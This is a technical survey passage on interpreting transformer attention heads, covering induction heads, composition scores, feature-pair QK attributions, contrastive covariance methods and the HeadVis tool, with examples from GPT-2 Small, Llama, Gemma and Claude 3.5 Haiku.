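1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Potter" to "Harry" and adds information about "Harry" to the residual stream at "Potter".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Harry" has a query for "Harry". Its key at "Potter" contains the information that the previous-token head put there, so the two match.
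3. The induction head attends to "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter" as the next token.

The second step is K-composition. The ordinary token table compares "Harry" with "Potter" and gives no hint of it. The relevant part of the score, for a query token q and a key at position j, is

e_q^T W_QK W_OV e_(j−1)

where W_QK belongs to the induction head, W_OV belongs to the previous-token head, and e_(j−1) is the embedding of the token before position j. Multiplying the two matrices by the token embeddings on both sides produces another token table. For an induction head, it should have high scores where the two tokens are the same.

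Elhage and colleagues checked this using eigenvalues. In the induction heads of their two-layer model, the eigenvalues of this table were strongly biased towards positive values, as were those of the OV tables. The test was not circular, because they had picked out the heads for a strong interaction between the two matrices, which could equally have produced negative eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help. A head that found no earlier copy attended to the first token and did nothing.

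This table is static, but how well it explains attention depends on where the earlier head attends in a given text. In general, that head's output is an average over all visible positions, weighted by its attention pattern. A previous-token head is convenient because its pattern hardly depends on the text. For other heads, one can multiply out the matrices but cannot know from the weights alone which token's information they will be applied to.

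In larger models, the first step also seems to depend less purely on position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found heads that carried "Aunt" to the following "Sally". These heads' attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side matching "title preceding name" features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, but they expect it to matter when several names with titles appear.

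### Scoring connections between heads

A model with 144 heads has thousands of pairs in which one head could affect another. To find the important ones from the weights, Elhage and colleagues measure how large the product of the two heads' matrices is compared with the matrices themselves. Later researchers call this the composition score. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in A. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK, and V-composition uses the later head's OV matrix instead. The score is 0 if the earlier head's output lies entirely in directions that the later head ignores, and it can be at most 1. Since random matrices also overlap somewhat, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

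In their two-layer model, the scores originally showed significant composition only between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. This was K-composition, and the second-layer heads turned out to be induction heads. The other heads seemed to work more or less alone, as sets of skip-trigrams.

A software bug caused part of that simplicity. In a correction to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Olah explains that their library for low-rank matrices reordered multiplications to save time. Reordering AB as BA preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has the rows (0,1) and (0,0), and B has the rows (1,0) and (0,0), then AB is zero while BA has a norm of 1. The library accidentally computed something close to a detector for induction heads. It measured how much a later head's queries used the subspace into which the earlier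 head had moved information, and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The bug affected only one diagram. The corrected version shows more composition overall, but K-composition with the previous-token head remains as important as before. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Before publishing the correction, Olah had acknowledged that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the induction heads in this model, which they had chosen because it seemed to be the simplest case of composition they could find. The behaviour on random tokens supports the general mechanism independently of the faulty scores.

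### Communication through single directions

Merullo and colleagues report in *Talking Heads* that even correctly computed composition scores in GPT-2 Small were not reliably higher for pairs of heads known to interact than for random pairs. They got a much clearer signal by using singular value decomposition to split the earlier head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one pieces and scoring each piece separately.

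One test of this used indirect object identification, where S-inhibition heads reduce the attention that the name mover L9H9 pays to the repeated name. One piece of the S-inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 that was five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's pieces. Each of the other three S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. L3H0, a head that detects repeated tokens, used two pieces to pass information to the S-inhibition heads through V-composition.

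Merullo and colleagues confirmed by intervention that these pieces matter. They measured inhibition as L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from a single head usually lowered inhibition by 7 to 14 per cent, though in L7H3 it had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring piece in every S-inhibition head reduced inhibition from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The size of a piece's singular value was therefore a poor guide to whether it carried this signal.

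The signal encoded position in a list rather than a particular name. Scaling one piece of L8H10 up or down made L9H9 avoid either the first or the second name, whichever names the prompt contained. For longer lists, the researchers varied three pieces together and found a region for each position in the list, though the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten items. Choosing the region that matched the right answer raised the model's accuracy at naming the missing item from 64 to 86 per cent for lists of three. This method requires knowing the answer, so it shows what the pieces control but is not a practical way to improve the model.

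Two results limit the method. It found no dominant piece in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, which is plausible because heads that compare whole tokens tend to use many directions. It can also find a connection without showing what the connection does. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for other heads connected to L9H9 and found L8H3, but they had to run the model to learn that L8H3 attends to plausible continuations, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". When they intervened, its effect on L9H9 was slight and inconsistent.

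### Comparing subspaces instead of strengths

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score is inherently biased towards large singular values. Suppose an earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, with strengths 10 and 1. Two later heads each read from two directions with strength 1. The first reads from the strong direction, the second reads from the weak one, and each also reads from a direction that the earlier head never writes to. Their composition scores are 0.70 and 0.07, although each shares exactly one direction with the earlier head. The larger score is justified only if inputs use all directions about equally, which researchers cannot establish from the weights alone. The score can also change markedly when researchers simplify the weights without changing the model's output.

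Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, compares only the subspaces. For Q-composition, it compares the subspace that the earlier head can write to with the subspace that the later head's queries depend on, each with d_head dimensions. The calculation starts with the pair of directions, one from each subspace, that have the smallest angle between them, then takes the next closest pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. It ranges from 0 to d_head, and in the example above it is 1 for both later heads. In GPT-2 Small, where the maximum is 64, random subspaces would average about 5.3.

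To test it, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small and measured how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles, most of them in indirect object identification. The figures combine precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Connection | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output to queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
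| Output to values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

Because 36 of the 144 heads counted as correct, picking at random should give a score of roughly 0.25. By that standard, the composition score contained almost no useful information about queries or values. The Projection Kernel was clearly better for queries and keys, but three other similarity measures beat it for values. The test also scores measures on whether they find heads that researchers already knew about. Even the kernel missed some known connections, such as those from heads that detect repeated tokens to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

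Ignoring strength also has a drawback, because a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. Both measures leave out normalisation and any signal that passes from one head to another through an MLP layer.

With rotary embeddings, composition scores for queries and keys can be calculated for each offset τ by using W_Q^T R_τ W_K in place of W_QK, although Merullo and colleagues considered them impossible to calculate. The Projection Kernel does not need this substitution, because rotating the queries leaves the subspace they depend on unchanged. However, it would have the same value at every offset, and Yamagiwa and colleagues have not tested whether it is informative in models with rotary embeddings.

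## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Comparing subspaces can show that one head reads from directions another head writes to, but not what information passes between them. A singular direction also may not represent a single property of the text. Sparse autoencoder features usually come with descriptions based on the passages where they are most active, so researchers also break down attention scores by feature.

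### From two vectors to a list of pairs

Let f_i be the direction of feature i, and let z_i be its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The vectors at the query and key positions are then

x_q = b + sum over i of z_i f_i + e_q

x_k = b + sum over j of z_j f_j + e_k

where b is a constant vector, and e_q and e_k are the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The activations z_i belong to the query position and the z_j to the key position, and most of them are zero. Substituting both expressions into x_q^T W_QK x_k gives

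score = sum over i and j of z_i z_j s_ij + terms with b + terms with errors, where s_ij = f_i^T W_QK f_j

The coefficient s_ij depends only on the QK matrix and the two feature directions, while the activations depend on the input. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this expansion on GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

Suppose a head has two relevant query-side features, "a name should come next" and "this is computer code", and two relevant key-side features, "first name" and "variable name". In an ordinary sentence, the query has an activation of 4 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The key is the token "Max", which is a first name but also common in code, so its activations are 3 and 2.

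| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Coefficient s_ij | Activations | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name next | First name | 1 | 4 and 3 | 12 |
| Name next | Variable name | −0.5 | 4 and 2 | −4 |
| Code | First name | 0 | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| Code | Variable name | 8 | 0 and 2 | 0 |

The four pairs together add 8 to the score. The pair with the largest coefficient adds nothing, because the "code" feature has no activation at the query position. In a program, where the query's activations might be 0 and 1, that pair would add 16 and the other three would add nothing.

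Like other constant vectors, b affects attention mostly from the query side. For example, Ge and colleagues found that head L1H1 of GPT-2 Small attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias term. The error terms are more of a problem because they have no description, so if they are large, much of the score remains unexplained.

Computing s_ij takes no forward pass, so a table of these coefficients is data-independent except that the autoencoder was trained on data. Another autoencoder would produce a different table. An autoencoder with 16,384 features gives about 268 million coefficients per head, but on a single input with 50 active features on each side, only 2,500 of them contribute to the attention score.

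### Feature tables without input text

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed such tables for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. They took the features at the end of one layer and calculated each pair's coefficient for every head in the next. They then applied the softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary sat alone at one position of an enormous text. From this simulated attention they picked out two kinds of feature:

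- A query specialist gives more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention to just ten key-side features in at least one head.
- A key hub receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten query-side features that attend to it most, again in at least one head.

Both kinds appeared at every depth in all three models, though each feature usually played such a role in only a few heads. In the Gemma 2 models, the number of specialists rose and fell every two layers, the same period with which these models alternate between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it. Llama 3.1 8B does not alternate, and its counts did not oscillate.

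Liu and Deng tested these predictions by running the models. They chose the prompt on which a specialist was most active, set the specialist's activation to zero, and measured how much attention changed in the relevant head. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of matching length. Removing a query specialist had a larger effect in at least 93 per cent of comparisons, and the median ratio between the two effects was between 43 and 2,161, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the median ratio was between 9 and 37.

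These are large differences, so the weights identify features that can steer attention. The test is less informative about the individual entries in the table, because deleting a query specialist removes its effect on every key at once. Attention would change even if the table listed the wrong key-side features for that specialist. The simulated softmax also counts rare features as heavily as common ones, and it assumes that each position has one feature, whereas real positions have many.

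Liu and Deng also compared features that promote a coherent set of output tokens with features that do not. In most layers of the Gemma 2 models, the features without a coherent set tended to have higher attention scores. A list of tokens would therefore poorly describe many of the features that matter most for attention in these models. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, however, features tied to particular input tokens could have higher scores than the rest.

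Entries in a feature table can also depend on one another. Suppose that a head compares the query and key along a single direction, on which feature A has a projection of 1 and feature B has −1. The table then shows positive scores for A with A and B with B, and negative scores for A with B in either order. A reader might count these as four separate relations, although they all come from the same single comparison in the weights.

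### Large weights between features that never meet

Some large coefficients arise by accident. When the head dimension is 64, thousands of features have to share a 64-dimensional space of queries and keys, so their vectors inevitably overlap. If the queries and keys pointed in random directions, the cosine between a typical pair would be only about 0.1 in size, but among 268 million pairs, a few would exceed 0.6 by chance.

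Training puts little pressure on a model to remove an overlap between two features that never occur in the same text. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) suggests that a model might even pack such features close together to save space for others. In that case, the largest entries in the table could be the least relevant ones. The post also points out that the coefficients don't include the features' magnitudes. If one feature typically has an activation of 20 and another 0.5, equal coefficients do not mean equal influence.

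Activation statistics can correct for both problems. One can rank pairs by s_ij times the average of z_i z_j over many pairs of query and key positions, instead of by s_ij alone. Suppose that "code" and "variable name" have a coefficient of 8 and are both active in one of 100,000 position pairs in a collection of novels, with activations that multiply to 2. They add 0.00016 to the average score. If "name next" and "first name" have a coefficient of 1 and are both active in one of 1,000 position pairs, with activations that multiply to 12, they add 0.012. The second pair now ranks higher because it adds 75 times as much to the average score, despite its smaller coefficient.

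In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers examined accidental connections in a one-layer transformer trained on text. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million weights between interpretable units (tokens, positions, features and output logits). They count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

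The researchers gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Size alone did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones, since both occurred at every size. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss based on natural logarithms), and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1.

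Most of the detailed examples concern weights that act directly on the output. The QK weights, which in this model connect tokens and positions, were generally less effective but followed the same patterns. Filtering still left the model too large to read, because even the most effective and helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters. The researchers suspect this is partly because their units were not the best ones.

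Any such filter depends on the data used to build it. Two features that never occur together in the sample still have a coefficient, so the pair affects attention at full strength if an unusual input brings them together. Discounting the pair gives a better description of how the head behaves on text like the sample, but could hide the behaviour that someone studying the weights hopes to predict.

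### Learning which pairs to keep

*Decomposing the QK circuit* goes further and trains a model to select the pairs. The researchers worked on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, in two steps:

1. They trained one sparse dictionary for queries and one for keys, each with 2,400 features. They rewarded the dictionaries mainly for reproducing the model's attention patterns, not the queries and keys themselves. Much of the variation in queries and keys affects only positions whose attention is close to zero anyway, and an ordinary autoencoder would spend capacity on it.
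2. They multiplied every coefficient by a learned number, called a mask, and penalised masks with many non-zero entries. Pairs that did not help to reproduce the attention pattern fell to zero.

With 12 heads per layer, each layer started with about 69 million coefficients. The mask removed more than 99.9 per cent of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000, and the attention patterns were still close to the originals. However, 80 to 95 per cent of the features had become completely inactive during training, so removing their pairs had no effect. The researchers put the share of pairs removed among the features still in use at 80 to 90 per cent, which is a better measure of how much the mask achieved.

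Some of the remaining pairs fit what was already known. On the indirect object task, the most active pair in each of L10H0, a name mover head, and L10H7, a copy suppression head, had a key-side feature for names. Several query-side features attended to this feature, including one that was active on titles that should precede a name. L10H0 responded more strongly to some of these query-side features than to others. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 Small may have several name movers because moving names consists of several tasks, which are divided among different heads.

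Another query-side feature was active on a large share of tokens, and the passages that activated it did not at first suggest a meaning. But one of its strongest partners in the table was a key-side feature active only on the marker at the start of the text. The query-side feature therefore seems to direct heads to that marker when there is nothing else for them to attend to.

The researchers believe they could have trained the dictionaries better, and many features and pairs remained hard to interpret. The method must also build the full table of coefficients before shrinking it, which may require too many computational resources for large models.

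### Attributing scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues avoid the full table by studying one prompt at a time. Only active features contribute to the score, so they can list the contribution of each active pair, z_i z_j s_ij, in order of size. They call these contributions QK attributions.

To choose which heads to examine, they first train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and trace the features that led to the model's answer. When a feature at one position influences a feature at a later position in the next layer, they calculate how much of that influence passed through each head. A head's contribution depends on how much the later position attends to the earlier one and on how well the head's OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. They then compute QK attributions for the heads with the largest contributions.

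The "Aunt Sally" prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" to the end attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only from the input to the heads' keys, leaving what the heads copied untouched. The model's prediction switched from "Sally" to generic aunt names, so the switch resulted from a change in attention.

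They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads take over. If so, the QK attributions correctly explain why a head attended, but do not predict what the model would do without that head.

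A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why separating the pairs helps. At the second "Mary", a query-side "Mary" feature matched a key-side "token after Mary" feature. "Name of aunt/uncle" features also matched each other. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. The head was therefore making at least two independent comparisons, which add up to a single score.

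Ge and colleagues had found a similar match in GPT-2 Small. Their text contains "WebM" twice, and the model has to predict the "M" after the second "Web". The induction head L5H1 attended to the first "M" mainly because a "Web" feature on the query side matched a "preceded by Web" feature on the key side. They traced the key-side feature mostly to L2H2, a head that attends to the previous token. This is a feature-level description of the K-composition that Elhage and colleagues described in their two-layer model.

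The match is less obvious in the multiple-choice case. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and correctly chose option B, 1945. The relevant heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened those features on option B. In two further experiments, they also strengthened them on option A or option C. They report that the changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

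They could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The features for the year and for the end of the war seemed to feed into the "correct answer" features, but error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

#### Heads that check whether a statement fits

The banana example was a surprise. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and if the question says red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of heads compared the colour directly with the banana:

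| Query-side and key-side features | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, banana | raised | lowered |
| Red, banana | lowered | raised |

With "yellow", the concordance heads attended to "banana" and activated a feature for plausible properties of things. With "red", the discordance heads attended to "banana" and activated a feature for statements that do not fit. "Banana" therefore had opposite effects depending on which heads attended to it, and this difference can't be seen without an explanation of attention.

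Kamath and colleagues then weakened a "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads for the question about yellow, and added a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, possibly because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, but failing one is enough to make it wrong.

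The concordance heads also seemed to check sums. When the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query-side feature in these heads for numbers at intervals of five matched the "5". Changing the 5 to a 6 reversed the signs.

The weights alone provide a further check that does not rely on the autoencoder's features. Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. This agrees with the explanation, because a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to match like with like. But they had already identified these heads from prompts. They could not have learned from the eigenvalues that the heads compare bananas with colours, and many other heads may have a similar skew for other reasons.

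An attribution can also separate a general task from the word it applies to. When the model completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small), weakening "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads made it predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

These are all selected prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect the heads to play only these roles on other text. Their interventions give good evidence about the features they changed, but not about the features and error terms they left unchanged. Researchers still have to search for competing positions by hand.

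### Rules that include competitors

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for some of these competitors automatically in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and tried to predict when each output feature would be active. Their basic rule is a skip-trigram with features in place of tokens. If key-side feature k occurs earlier and query-side feature q occurs now, the output feature should be active. This requires s_qk to be positive and the head's value weights to turn k into the output feature.

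For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues collected up to 10,000 candidate pairs from the weights. They ranked the pairs once using only the weights and once using gradients on a small set of texts to estimate how much each pair affected the output feature. The gradient ranking found the same share of active cases with fewer rules but produced more false alarms. They report that about 100 rules describe most features well, although later layers need more rules and fit less well.

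One first-layer feature, for example, was largely explained by an earlier "If" and a current "then". The overall test was fairly easy, however. It measured how well the rules distinguished the 100 texts with the highest activations from 100 random texts with none, and it left out the weaker activations in between.

Describing some features also requires a rule about what must be absent from the text. One feature was active at the end of web addresses, when "com" followed an earlier "://". If "twitter" also occurred, it drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. A reader would not learn this from passages that activate the feature, because "twitter" is missing from them. Friedman and colleagues searched the weights for such distractors, which are key-side features with a higher coefficient than k and a negative effect on the output feature. Their figures for the share of features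 that have a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority.

To test whether distractors matter, a first-layer feature's distractor word was added one to four times at the beginning of texts that activated the feature. The feature's average activation fell further with each added copy. In ordinary text, 5 to 25 per cent of examples that matched a rule also contained a distractor. Possible distractors can therefore be listed from the weights, and data can then be used to measure how often they interfere.

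A third type of rule depends on counts. One first-layer feature tended to be more active the more often "games" had appeared, which no rule about a single earlier token can express. The rules also assume that one feature at each position determines the outcome, and that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption has to be true. For example, a head may attend to the previous token because of its position but copy information about whether that token is an adjective.

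### Contrasting keys that match with keys that do not

All of these methods need a dictionary of features, and a poor dictionary produces a poor list of pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead from a property that the researcher chooses, and find the part of a head's queries and keys that compares it. Their method requires no training:

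1. Collect many queries q. For each, find a key k+ that matches it in the chosen property and a key k− that does not, with everything else the same on average.
2. Multiply each query by each key to form the matrix q k^T, which contains the product of every entry of q with every entry of k.
3. Average these matrices over the matching keys and over the non-matching keys, and subtract the second average from the first.
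4. Apply singular value decomposition to the difference. The number of large singular values gives the number of dimensions that the property takes up, and the singular directions show where it lies in the queries and in the keys.

The diagonal entries of q k^T sum to the dot product of q and k, so the diagonal entries of the difference matrix sum to the average amount by which the scores of matching keys exceed those of the others.

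Suppose a head has queries and keys with two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second holds something unrelated. A fruit query is (1, u), a fruit key is (1, v), and an animal key is (−1, v). Subtracting the animal key's product matrix from the fruit key's leaves a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2u, 0). If u averages to zero over many queries, the average of these matrices has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). It has rank 1, and its singular direction is the first entry alone, for both queries and keys.

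#### A test with known answers

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task. Each head received 16 items, each with a label and two hidden variables, and a selector with the same hidden variables as one of the items. The head had to attend to that item and output its label. Each variable consisted of several independent coordinates, so the researchers knew how many dimensions the method should find.

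It found the right number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed together. Swapping both variables' coordinates between the correct key and another key moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

When the head had too few dimensions, it compressed the two variables into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered their true sizes. Even with enough dimensions, the head treated each coordinate separately, although the researchers had defined several coordinates as one variable. The method therefore finds where a head compares the property the researchers ask about, but the head may not use that property as a unit.

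#### Categories and boxes

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in these models act as filters: given a list of items and a category such as fruit, they attend to the items in that category. In the Llama heads, each of five categories took up a single dimension. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that lay in these five dimensions, attention shifted from one category towards the other, far more than when they swapped the parts in a random subspace. The shift was incomplete, so the heads must also use something else.

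A second set of prompts described nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. If the question is about the jam, and the jam was the second object mentioned, a head can find the right box by that order or by the word "jam" itself. Lee and colleagues isolated order by comparing boxes in the right and wrong places in the list, and isolated the word by changing which object the question asked about. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word nine or ten.

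Swapping either part alone between two keys moved some attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The objects in the order test were absent from the queries used to find the order dimensions, so the result does not depend on memorised words.

Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word, and a remainder. In one example, the order part somewhat favored box B and the word part somewhat favored box A, although both boxes were wrong. These mistakes may not show in the attention pattern, because the softmax can reduce a lower-scoring position's share almost to zero.

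The split is partly arbitrary. If the order and word subspaces overlap, the researchers attribute the overlap to whichever part they remove first. They also work with queries and keys rather than residual-stream vectors, so the division between a feature and the remainder depends on the arbitrary matrix M, although the rank of the difference matrix does not.

The main practical limit of contrasts is that researchers must know what to look for. A contrast between fruit and animals cannot show that a head also responds to order, but a list of QK attributions might include a feature nobody expected. However, the contrast does not depend on whether an autoencoder learned a separate feature for fruit.

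## Testing a head over many inputs and by intervention

An explanation based on a single prompt, or on prompts built around one property, may cover only a small part of what a head does. To check this, researchers run the model on many texts and collect the head's attention patterns. The results depend heavily on which texts they choose.

### How the choice of texts affects the answer

Random tokens remove meaning and grammar, so a head that still attends to the previous token is probably responding to position. When a random sequence is repeated, the model can predict the next token only by finding the earlier copy. With a task template, such as the indirect object sentences, researchers know in advance which tokens matter. A broad sample of ordinary text shows what a head does most often, but it mixes many behaviours and contains few examples of the rare ones.

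L10H7 in GPT-2 Small seemed to behave differently on different kinds of input. On indirect object sentences it lowered the logit of the correct name, so it was labelled a "negative name mover". On repeated random tokens it did the opposite of induction, lowering the logit of the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. McDougall and colleagues then sampled from the 5 per cent of cases in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, where the head had the most effect. They found that 80 per cent of the sample were copy suppression, in which earlier layers predict a token that appears in the context and the head suppresses it. This explains both of the narrower results. That 5 per cent of cases accounts for about half of the head's benefit to the model, so the 80 per cent figure may not hold for the other half.

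### Behavioural scores

A behavioural score reduces a head's attention patterns to one number. The simplest example is

previous-token score = average over query positions i of (share of position i − 1)

An induction score similarly averages the attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier copy.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, computes six such scores for every head and divides each by a baseline for attention to other positions. A head counts as part of the induction circuit if its ratio is at least 50. The stated formula uses evenly spread attention as the baseline, which would limit the ratio to about 255 in a text of 256 tokens. But Xu reports previous-token ratios in the millions for some heads, so the baseline is presumably the attention that other positions actually receive. Such ratios exaggerate differences between heads that attend almost entirely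 to one token. A head that gives that token 99.9 per cent of its attention scores about ten times as high as one that gives it 99 per cent.

Labelling each head by its highest score can also hide what it does. In Pythia 410M and models with about a billion parameters, at least 70 per cent of heads get the label "first token", including some that also do induction. In a 124-million-parameter model, about a fifth of the "previous token" labels failed at one or more of the five query positions Xu tried.

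None of these scores shows why a head attends where it does. A head with a previous-token score of 0.6 may respond to position, or it may respond to content, like the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that linked a first name to the title before it. Testing the head on random tokens would help distinguish the two. Because the score is an average, it is also the same for a head that always gives the previous token 60 per cent of its attention and one that gives it all of its attention 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise.

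### HeadVis

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool that shows the attention patterns behind such scores. A user picks a head from a scatter plot of all the heads in the model, with a choice of scores for the axes. The tool then displays:

- texts from a broad dataset, grouped by how strongly the head attends, with lines from each token to the tokens it attends to
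- the query and key tokens with the highest average attention
- plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, reduced to the few directions in which they vary most
- QK attributions for any pair of tokens, and a similar breakdown of what the head copies

Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, ignores the first position when it ranks texts, presumably because so many heads attend there by default. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the website Neuronpedia offers the tool for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. They used the same dataset for every model, so behaviours rare in that dataset may not show up.

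Luger and colleagues studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One seemed at first to do ordinary induction, but in a poem it also attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. QK attribution showed that a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied the line break, as in literal induction. Other heads matched words across languages or matched "aunt" with "uncle". An induction score misses these cases because it counts only exact repeats.

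#### One head with three jobs

Anthropic researchers already knew of one early-layer head from a study of how the model tracks line width. On that task, the head attended from one line break to the previous one. On varied text, it also attended between the parts of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs, and covered most of the examples.

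Even then, the description was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this limit.

The plots are only a starting point, because a direction in which queries vary a lot need not affect attention. The layout of queries and keys also depends partly on the arbitrary matrix M. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool that plots queries and keys from many texts together, uses a similar freedom to adjust the layout. It adds the same vector to all of a head's keys, which moves them closer to the queries on the plot without changing any attention pattern.

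#### One job in many forms

The results were less clear for a middle-layer head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On broad text, none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions, but they included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the head matched a query-side feature for content the model was about to produce with a key-side feature that marked this content as relevant. The specific features differed in each case, and the plots showed one continuous cloud.

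The features whose keys were most similar to the key of the "correct answer" feature also marked relevant content, even though they were nearly perpendicular to that feature in the residual stream. Angles between keys depend on M too, so this is only suggestive. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, helping the model repeat earlier content, but they do not have a description precise enough to check against every example.

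#### A rule that is hard to see in ordinary text

The last head attended between places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. In a hand-written sentence listing countries, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only one outside Europe. Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed a country's cities but wrongly included one foreign city. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

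The head's weights create this preference. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. Between the head's queries for countries and its keys for their own cities, the figure was −0.47, while for foreign cities it was about zero. (The size of these last two figures depends on M, but the sign of each individual similarity does not.)

In the dataset, the rule was much harder to recognise. In a text about a trip to Zambia, 87 per cent of the head's attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", went to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 8 per cent, as the rule predicts. When 51 other African countries were substituted instead, the median was 27 per cent, well above 8 but far below 87, so the rule seems to explain only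 part of the original attention.

Luger and colleagues examined only one query and one key at a time, so they would have missed any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

### Changing where a head attends

Researchers have to intervene on a head to test whether the model relies on it. A token table shows only which tokens the head would attend to most, and an attention pattern shows only where it did attend. Even when the head attends to a token, it may copy nothing useful from it, later layers may not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information.

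The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. If the model then does worse, the head probably matters. But ablation is a poor test of a QK explanation, because it removes the information the head copies as well as the effect of its attention pattern.

A more specific test changes only the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, makes selected heads attend equally to all visible positions, so at the tenth token each position gets 10 per cent of the attention. The heads still copy information, but where they attend no longer depends on the text. The paper does this to random sets of four or six of a layer's eight heads, and to all eight.

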